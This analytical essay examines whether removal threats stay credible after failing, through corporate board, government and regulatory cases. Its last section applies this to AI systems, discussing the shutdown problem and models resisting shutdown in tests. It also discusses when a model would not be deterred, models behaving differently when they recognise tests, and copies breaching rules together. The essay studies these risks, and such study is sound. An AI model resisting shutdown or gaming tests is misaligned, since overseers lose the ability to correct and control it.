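Nvidia's board seemed better prepared. Jensen Huang, who had run the chipmaker for 33 years, had acknowledged a relationship with a businesswoman whom US officials suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, a suspicion he disputes. The independent directors had already begun an investigation when, on 11 November, the press reported a second relationship, with a senior executive who worked for him, and that the board was preparing to remove him. The shares fell by as much as 10%, according to The Irish Times' *Nvidia board weighs Huang's future as shares tumble* (2026).

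Huang resigned before the board dismissed him. Nvidia announced the resignation on 12 November without giving a reason. It named Colette Kress, its finance chief for 13 years, as interim chief executive, appointed Harvey Jones as its first board chair and began looking for a permanent successor. *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the shares opened more than 14% down before recovering to a 7% loss.

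The board never carried out its threat. If the reports were right, Huang left because he expected to be fired, so the threat worked at that stage. But the board failed to keep him out. A target considering a breach cares about both being forced out and being kept out, because a resignation that lasts 11 days is a fairly small penalty.

On 17 November, Huang wrote on X that he would be honoured to return if the directors wanted him. On a call with analysts the same day, Jones answered that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" (Hanson, 2026, *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*). He said the resignation followed the disclosure of behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. The next day he told employees that it had also involved a lack of candour. Six days after the call, the directors voted unanimously to bring Huang back.

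The chair's statement was a commitment of the weak kind that Schelling described. Because it was public, going back on it would embarrass the directors. But the board could do so without anyone else's agreement, and the statement described an intention, which can change.

Nvidia's shares were up about 34% by midday on 23 November, and the S&P 500 was up 5%, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). If the whole rise reflected Huang's worth to shareholders, they had valued the company without him at only about three-quarters of its value with him. That probably overstates his importance, because his return also ended the uncertainty and showed that the company had the president's support. The shares had fallen much less on the day he resigned.

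Donald Trump said he had spoken to the board "directly and indirectly" about rehiring Huang, as Bomey (2026) reported in *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang*. The president had no formal power over the decision. But the US government controls which chips Nvidia can export, so the directors had reason to worry about refusing him. Elon Musk and many company founders had also campaigned for Huang's return.

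This makes it hard to tell whether the board gave way because of the financial loss or because of the president. The board refused Huang's offer on 17 November, when the shares had already fallen, so something later must have changed its mind. The shares fell sharply that week, and by the time of the reinstatement the company had lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value in a few weeks. The president intervened during the same period. Dan Ives, an investment analyst, said the board knew it had no choice, but either kind of pressure could have convinced it of that.

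Nvidia gave a different explanation. It said the board had talked to Huang and was satisfied with his candour and his ability to lead. Input from senior levels of the government had also made the directors confident that he posed no national security risk, the company said. A reversal on those grounds would do little to weaken the board's threat. But the government's input had no bearing on whether Huang had broken the code of conduct, and the directors acted before their own investigation had finished.

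### How the two cases compare

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the chief executive left | Four directors dismissed him | Resigned, reportedly as the board prepared to remove him |
| Loss from holding out | Almost the whole staff | A large part of the company's market value |
| Chief executive's alternative | A job at Microsoft, with his staff | None that played a part in the dispute |
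| Preparation | No warning to investors or staff, no full inquiry | Experienced interim chief executive, investigation under way |
| Pressure from above | None from government; strong pressure from investors | The president asked for his return |
| Time until the reversal | 4 days | 11 days |
| Directors afterwards | Three of the four who dismissed him left | All stayed |

Preparation seems to have given Nvidia's board an extra week. Kress, the interim chief executive, knew the company well, and the board turned Huang down on the day Nvidia reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. OpenAI went through two interim chief executives in three days. Yet both removals failed, which is a reason not to rely too much on succession plans. Kress could run the company, but investors valued it less without Huang in charge.

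The alternative job mattered at OpenAI because it gave the staff somewhere to go. Huang didn't need one, since investors can sell their shares without a job offer. A board that wants to remove a popular founder therefore has to consider several groups, any of which might make the removal too damaging.

Both cases fit the renegotiation view's central claim that a punishment is hard to sustain when the punisher is losing heavily from it. They fit Press's emphasis on present interests equally well. Neither supports the idea that a target has to promise better conduct to be forgiven. The main offers came from other people, who were helping to cause the board's loss and could relieve it.

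The decision can also hurt the directors themselves. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman lost their seats by giving way. Nvidia's directors gave way and kept theirs, though some governance experts wanted them to resign for it. If they had held out, shareholders might have voted them off. A director who expects to be blamed either way has less reason to hold out when doing so would also cut the company's value by a quarter.

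### What each board could threaten afterwards

Nvidia's critics thought the board could no longer control Huang at all. Peter Cohan of Babson College said Huang had seen that he could do anything he wanted (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*). Bomey reported that Peter Jaworski, who teaches business ethics at Georgetown, asked what constraints the board could still put on Huang's behaviour. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale expected other executives to feel free to break the rules on relationships at work.

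These are predictions made within a day or so of the reversal. Cohan's is plausible about dismissal, because another attempt would probably cause a similar fall in the share price. A board that considered only shareholder value would now dismiss Huang only for something likely to lose the company more than his departure would, and ordinary breaches of a code of conduct are much less damaging than that.

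Sonnenfeld's prediction is less convincing. An ordinary vice-president can't expect the president of the United States to telephone the board, and Nvidia's share price would barely move if one left. Vice-presidents have learned that Nvidia makes exceptions for Huang. They may resent it, and some may take the rules less seriously, but they have little reason to expect the same treatment.

The board also kept some smaller powers. Jones remained chair, and the investigation into the foreign intelligence effort continued. A new committee of independent directors would oversee export controls and national security, and the company was looking for a chief compliance officer. None of these measures requires Huang to leave, so investors have no obvious reason to panic. The measures might make a future breach more likely to be discovered, but it is unclear what the board would do about it. Huamani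 and Chan note that four of the ten directors had served since the 1990s, and experts told them that such long service can weaken a board's independence.

Other overseers were still investigating, including the FBI, congressional committees, California's attorney general and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share trading. PBS News reported that at a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang apologised for falling short of the company's standards and said he now believed that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. So he could still be made to answer questions in public, although the board had little to do with that. He had been back for less than two weeks, which is too short a time to judge how he would behave.

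OpenAI has had more time. Its new board adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which could make it harder for a chief executive to control what directors hear. WilmerHale's findings also made clear that the power of dismissal was intact, so a later board could lawfully dismiss Altman after a fuller inquiry and with better evidence. It would still risk the staff siding with him, though a rival would find it much harder to hire several thousand people than the 770 who worked there in 2023.

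Little evidence shows how the board's failure to remove Altman changed anyone's conduct. The delays OpenAI's safety committee obtained suggest that overseers can still use their milder powers. But nobody knows how often Altman would have defied the board if it had never tried to dismiss him, or if the dismissal had lasted. A period without open conflict could mean that he was being careful, that the new directors agreed with him, or that they had stopped asking difficult questions.

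### How often boards remove chief executives

Two famous reversals are a poor guide to how often removals fail, because people soon forget the removals that work. *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* (Tian, Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2026) compares Huang with chief executives who didn't come back. Boeing removed Harry Stonecipher in 2005 over an affair that broke its code of conduct. Hewlett-Packard forced Mark Hurd out in 2010 because his expense reports had hidden his relationship with a contractor. Steve Jobs returned to Apple, but only after 12 years.

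Removing Hurd hurt Hewlett-Packard. Its shares fell by about 8% on the next trading day, roughly as much as Nvidia's fell on the day Huang resigned. Larry Ellison, who ran the software company Oracle, publicly attacked the decision and soon gave Hurd a job. The board still didn't take him back, so a loss of that size doesn't force every board to reverse its decision. However, Hurd had run Hewlett-Packard for only five years, and its staff didn't threaten to follow him.

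Forced departures are uncommon. The economist Lucian Taylor reported in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010) that about 2% of chief executives of large American companies are forced out each year. The accounting firm PwC found a higher rate among the world's 2,500 largest listed companies. About 17.5% of them changed chief executive in 2018, and roughly a fifth of those changes were forced, or about 3.5% of companies. Among 500 large companies, these rates would produce between 30 and 53 forced departures in the three years between the two cases. If boards often reversed such decisions within a fortnight, the reversals would be unlikely to make front-page news.

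The fact that removals usually hold doesn't show that boards are firm, because directors choose when to act and presumably do so most often when they expect little resistance. Taylor's model can explain the low rate of dismissals only if boards behave as though replacing a chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. In the model, most of that figure reflects entrenchment, meaning that directors are reluctant to act for reasons of their own, and only a small part reflects real losses for shareholders.

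If Taylor is right, boards' fear of loss protects far more chief executives than the record of failed removals suggests, because most boards that can't face a removal never attempt one. Two public cases are also least able to test this form of the renegotiation view, because a chief executive who knows that the directors would rather overlook a breach may never even get a warning, and nobody outside the boardroom would know about the breach.

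## Do government bans and licence suspensions hold up after a contested use?

When a board backs down, it has usually chosen to, whereas a court may stop a government agency that wants to press on. The agency then loses some authority, but not necessarily its reputation for resolve.

In the running example, the target saw a 50% chance of an attempt and a 50% chance that the attempt would hold. It complied because the overall chance, 25%, was above the 20% needed to deter it. Suppose a developer starts with the same estimates for the loss of its licence. If the regulator then backs down in another company's case, the developer might cut its estimate of an attempt to 25%. The overall chance falls to 12.5%, and the developer breaches. If the regulator instead fights that case to the end and loses in court, the developer might raise the chance of an attempt to 80% and cut the chance that it would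 hold to 30%. The overall chance is then 24%, and the developer still complies.

How far the second figure falls depends on exactly what the court decided. In the largest AI dispute of this kind so far, two courts reached opposite conclusions.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous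 weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

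Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation was dated 3 March.

The threat didn't make Anthropic agree, but Hegseth carried it out almost at once, so there was little reason to doubt that the Pentagon would act on its threats. It was unclear whether the law allowed this one.

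### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and each sent Anthropic to a different court.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: designation blocked | 8 April: designation left in force |
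| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking out. In its four-page justification, the Pentagon objected to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin saw little sign of a real security fear. Anthropic can't access a model once the military has it, and the military tests each model before using it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the justification, emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a contract. The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had kept quiet, and that it wouldn't have kept negotiating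 if it had objected to the speech.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court sided with the government on the other law. According to its ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

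The judges in Washington split over whether the 2018 law requires bad intent. The law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system to "deny" its use. The majority read these words as requiring no hostile motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She objected that the majority's reading makes a supplier a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, shares that worry.

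The Pentagon's side also has a serious argument. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. An army that has built its planning around a model can't easily replace it in the middle of an operation.

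The two courts also weighed the facts differently. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lin gave this little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Lin found that the limits on the Pentagon's version were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

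The September ruling may not be the last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a database entry updated in mid-November, lists the case as ongoing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

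### What was left of the threat

The broadest penalties fared worst in court. Lin blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain survived on appeal. Nobody disputed the mildest penalty, ending the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic in the ordinary way, and Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to do so. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the Pentagon had used a rarely used law instead of ordinary procurement channels.

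This is decent evidence for graded penalties. Both laws allow an exclusion only if less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and Lin found nothing in the government's documents about which ones it had considered. An overseer that had tried a smaller penalty first could have cited it. The government's lawyers also conceded in court that contractors could go on using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, although Hegseth's announcement had plainly forbidden it.

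But if the Pentagon mainly wanted to discourage other suppliers from refusing, ending one contract might not have been enough. A supplier that loses a contract like the one Anthropic won in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, can sell elsewhere. Losing every customer that also sells to the military would be much harder to withstand.

Having two legal bases helped the Pentagon a great deal. After one failure, the target saw a 50% chance of another attempt and a 30% chance that it would succeed, or 15% overall. If the overseer can act under two laws, and each has a separate 30% chance of surviving in court, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. That raises the overall chance to about 25%, which is enough to make the target comply. The gain would be smaller if both cases depended on the same legal question. The Pentagon's two laws differed in an important term, because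 one refers to "any person" and the other to "an adversary", and the first is much easier to apply to an American company.

The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that, a week after the Pentagon lost in court in San Francisco, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". The defeat doesn't seem to have weakened the Pentagon's resolve. But Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, noted that the administration did not entirely agree about the company. In April the White House had held talks with Amodei about Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency was starting to use it. A developer whose model the government badly needs might conclude that it could survive a designation too.

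The exclusion also hurt Anthropic while the courts were still deciding. More than 100 business customers contacted it in alarm, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The government pointed out that the company's valuation had gone up, and Lin replied that her court had blocked most of the penalties since March. Even if Anthropic wins its rehearing, that won't undo the months the Pentagon spent replacing Claude.

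In one filing, the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever its contract said. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have saved the company. That is probably too strong a claim about February, since Michael was still trading drafts on 4 March. But suppliers who read the filing now have some reason to wonder whether giving in would be enough to avoid punishment.

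### What other developers did

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It said the agreement allowed all lawful uses but preserved OpenAI's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

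Anthropic's rivals had other reasons to agree, so their agreement doesn't show that the threat worked on them. Hegseth had already ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, and a rival could win Anthropic's business by signing. Hegseth also told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. If that was true, they didn't need deterring. A developer restoring limits after the August ruling, or dropping them after the September one, would be stronger evidence that the threat had an effect.

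The effect on customers is easier to see. Military contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Claude before any court had ruled. After the September decision, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor loses little by switching to another model and might lose its main customer if it doesn't, so even a small chance that the ban will hold is enough to make it switch. A developer has more to lose by giving up a principle it has publicly defended.

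Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Anthropic argued in its rehearing request that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Both had an interest in stressing the danger. But if they are right, companies still fear a power that one court had called illegal a month earlier.

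### Cruise loses its permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has a wider range of penalties for self-driving cars, and it used several on Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the department asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October another driver's car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public, with immediate effect. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It had concluded that Cruise had not properly disclosed the dragging. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise kept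 its permit to test with a safety driver.

Cruise didn't fight the suspension. It stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, its chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 it paid several modest penalties, including $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator. That November it admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later, and Cruise never got its driverless permits back.

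Cruise's suspension is the clearest case here of a removal that lasted, but conditions were unusually good for the regulator. The department could enforce the suspension without Cruise's help, because a driverless car on a public road without a permit is illegal and easy to spot. It had already used a milder penalty, in line with the enforcement pyramid. California also lost little by acting, because Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept carrying passengers in the same city.

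The fines were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. If other operators learned to tell regulators everything, they must have learned it from the suspension of Cruise's permits rather than from the fines.

### Tesla keeps its licence

The same department took much longer over Tesla. In 2022 it accused the carmaker of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", because the cars need an attentive driver. An administrative judge heard the case in 2025 and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California.

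On 16 December 2025 the department adopted the decision but put the manufacturing suspension on hold, which spared Tesla's Fremont factory. It also gave the company time to change its marketing before the sales suspension took effect. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would not be suspended. Tesla still went to court to overturn the finding that its advertising had been misleading.

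The department announced the condition in advance and lifted the threat when Tesla met it, so this wasn't a failed use. Dropping the factory suspension probably made the remaining threat more believable, since Tesla could reasonably have doubted that the state would close a large factory and hurt thousands of workers who had nothing to do with the advertising.

The weakness is that Tesla faced no penalty for the years before it complied. Suppose a breach gains a company 2 units a year and the regulator takes three years to reach a decision. A company that can then escape all punishment by stopping comes out 6 units ahead. A conditional suspension therefore gives a company almost no reason to avoid a breach, although it does give it a good reason to end one. The same schedule would work poorly for a developer that released a dangerous model, because the harm might be done before the regulator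 reached a decision.

### Arthur Andersen and the penalty nobody wanted to repeat

The case of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows how an automatic penalty can discourage an overseer from using a power at all. Andersen had audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in. Prosecutors charged the firm itself with obstruction in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. Federal rules barred firms with a criminal conviction from auditing public companies, so Andersen, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, gave up that work by the end of August.

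In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then Andersen had around 200 employees, and the reversal couldn't revive it. The firm's removal was permanent even though a court had legally blocked this use of the threat, and other companies would have learned that an indictment alone may be enough to destroy them.

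Prosecutors drew a different lesson and turned increasingly to deferred prosecution agreements, in which they file a charge but don't pursue it so long as the company pays, cooperates and reforms. In August 2005 they made one with KPMG, another of the big accounting firms, over illegal tax shelters. KPMG paid $456 million and survived, whereas a conviction might have left large companies with only three firms to choose from.

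The timing suggests that the reversal wasn't the main cause, since the Justice Department was already encouraging such agreements in 2003, when Andersen's conviction still stood. By then, prosecutors had changed their estimate of how much a conviction harms innocent people. If the strength of a threat depends on what the overseer would lose by carrying it out, the threat to convict a big firm was weaker after 2002 because the first use had succeeded so completely.

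Prosecutors may have drawn too strong a conclusion from Andersen's collapse. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff later looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none. Andersen was unusual because its business depended almost entirely on its reputation and its right to sign audits. A company that makes aircraft or trains AI models would still have its factories or its models after a conviction.

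### Boeing breaks its agreement

A deferred prosecution agreement is supposed to preserve the threat of prosecution, and Boeing's case tested whether it does. In January 2021 prosecutors charged the company with deceiving the aviation regulator about software on the 737 MAX, after two crashes had killed 346 people. Under a three-year agreement, Boeing promised to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and to improve its compliance programme.

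On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three years ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce the programme it had promised. Boeing said it had complied. Prosecutors could now take the original charge to trial.

The Justice Department never took Boeing to trial. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and pay a second fine of $243.6 million, but in December a judge rejected the deal, objecting to its terms for choosing an outside monitor. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department settled for an agreement that required no guilty plea. Boeing promised to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the victims' families. In November the judge dismissed the charge because he thought he had no authority to refuse, though he disagreed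 that dismissal served the public interest.

The overseer found a breach and had the penalty ready, but gave it up in negotiations, roughly as Farrell and Maskin would predict. Boeing is one of only two large airliner makers and a major military supplier, and a trial would have been a risk for both sides. The agreement also let prosecutors decide how to respond to a breach, so the penalty was not automatic. A company with its own agreement might now expect a breach to bring further financial penalties and some embarrassment, which is still more than Tesla faced.

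The aviation regulator did better with a smaller power. In January 2024 it barred Boeing from making more than 38 of the planes a month, and it kept that limit until October 2025. It could enforce the limit without a court or a settlement because Boeing can't deliver aircraft without its approval. But Boeing's own problems kept production below 38 for much of that time, which made the limit easier to sustain.

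### Powers to withdraw an AI model

Regulators have already restricted AI products under older laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data. The American export order against Anthropic in June 2026 was also a quick suspension that ended when the company made changes.

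The European Union's AI Act contains a power designed for this purpose. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models that were already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. The July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

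The Commission can work through several steps:

1. It asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this with a formal alert.
3. It can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
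4. It can require the developer to comply with the rules or, after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, to reduce the risk.
5. It can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

This looks a lot like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but the Commission doesn't have to try milder measures first. The dialogue is optional, and the Act requires only that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". That flexibility would help in an emergency. It also gives a developer something to argue about in court, as happened when Lin asked the Pentagon what milder measures it had considered.

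The Commission depends on the developer to carry out a withdrawal. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, after giving it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

For some developers that may not be enough. Suppose a company has worldwide sales of €50 billion, including €10 billion from the EU at a profit margin of 20%. Withdrawing its only model from the EU for a year would cost it €2 billion in profit, while the largest fine for refusing would be €1.5 billion. If it expected just one fine, it would do better to refuse. To comply, it would have to believe that the Commission would fine it again, or that European business customers would drop a model the Commission had ordered off the market. The reaction of Anthropic's customers suggests that many would.

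American states have weaker enforcement powers. California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation but doesn't provide for withdrawing a model.

By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have ordered any developer to restrict or withdraw a model under the Act. It had held that power for only four months, and the steps required before an order take time. For now, developers can judge how it might use the power only from how it has used its powers in other fields. They will learn much more from its first order to withdraw a model, so the Commission would do well to choose a case in which the breach is easy to prove and European customers can switch to another model.

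## Does any of this hold when the threatened party is an AI system?

The European Commission's power to withdraw a model, if it deters anyone, deters the developer's managers. An operator might also hope that the prospect of shutdown will deter the AI system itself, as the prospect of dismissal can restrain a chief executive. But shutdown is a penalty only if the system prefers to keep running, and retraining is a penalty only if it prefers to keep its present goals. The system must also foresee that a breach will bring the penalty, and believe that it can avoid the penalty by complying.

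"Prefer" here means "reliably choose" and implies nothing about feelings. A system could prefer to keep running simply because it can't finish a task once it is switched off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved that agents meeting a few innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they have to give something up to do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that such arguments leave out what else the system values. If it also cares about people's wishes, a request to stop gives it a reason to stop.

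Some AI models have acted to avoid shutdown in tests, and *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of seven models complied in every scenario. But the threat of shutdown deters a system only if it would give up a gain to keep running, and a system that continues its task after being asked to stop may not be willing to do that.

### Why a model may have little to lose

Schelling wrote that "one more step and I shoot" deters only if it comes with the assurance "and if you stop I won't". In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, because a powerful state can punish a target even after it complies. They asked Americans to imagine a dispute with China. Respondents found China's threats more credible and its assurances less credible when it was stronger,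 and they found its assurances more credible when it had a record of restraint.

An operator has far more power over an AI model than any state has over another. It can switch off, retrain or replace the model without explanation. The threat is therefore credible, but the model has good reason to doubt any assurance that it will be spared if it complies.

Developers also retire models for ordinary commercial reasons. A model that expects its developer to replace it next month, however it behaves, has less reason to give in to a threat of shutdown. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, describes a similar problem with South Africa in the 1970s and 1980s. The country's leaders refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because they thought sanctions over apartheid would continue whatever they did about the weapons.

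Suppose a model gains 1 from each month it runs and has ten months left. It would lose 10 if removed now, as in the running example, and gain 2 from a breach.

| Months until planned retirement | Loss from removal now | Chance of removal needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20% |
| 5 | 5 | 40% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | Even certain removal isn't enough |

Models are often in service for only a short time. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. On its first day, a model that expected to last four months would need to see a 50% chance of removal for the threat to deter it, and the chance needed would rise every day after that.

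A model that has already committed a serious breach may have nothing left to lose either. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* cites research which found that the death penalty doesn't deter further murders, even if it deters a first one. If an operator always deletes a model after one lie, the threat of deletion gives a model that has lied once no reason to stop.

### Who would remember a failed shutdown

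Unlike a chief executive, who would remember surviving an attempted dismissal, a single run of an AI model usually starts with no memory of earlier runs, unless the operator gives it notes or records. If an operator tries and fails to stop one run, the next run of the same model may have no information about the attempt, in which case the failure can't weaken a threat to that run.

Later models may well learn of a failed use, though, because developers train them on huge amounts of published text. Biyani and colleagues warn that test scenarios can enter training data this way. News reports of a botched shutdown can too. The next generation of models might therefore learn of the failure months or years later, along with whatever explanation people had published by then. A bare report that an operator backed down could do more harm than a full account of a fault that the operator has since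 fixed.

Every copy of a model has the same training, so all start with the same record of how past threats turned out. Once the training data includes an account of the operator backing down, having done so quietly no longer limits the damage. The copies may also reason alike, so thousands could break the rules at about the same time, before the operator could make an example of one.

Running many copies also weakens assurance. Suppose an operator will withdraw a model entirely if any copy commits a breach, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of doing so by accident. With 1,000 copies running, a copy that behaves perfectly still faces a 63% chance of withdrawal because of a breach by another copy. A deliberate breach raises the chance of withdrawal to 100%. That increase of 37 points is above the 20 needed to deter. With 2,000 copies, the increase is only 14 points, which is too small to deter.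 The operator could avoid this problem by stopping only the copy at fault, but a copy that was about to finish its task would lose very little.

Operators have one advantage over boards because they can test the same model's reaction to a threat a thousand times, which a board can't do with a chief executive. The tests are less useful if the model recognises them and behaves differently during them.

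### The off-switch game

An overseer doesn't need to threaten a system that has its own reason to accept shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

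Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. The robot doesn't know which, but the human can usually tell.

| What the robot does | If the action is good (60%) | If it is harmful (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to an overseer who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
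| Defers to an overseer who errs 40% of the time | +6 | −4 | 2 |

Deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 6 because the robot carries out the good actions and the overseer stops the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot never does worse by deferring to a human who always chooses correctly, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

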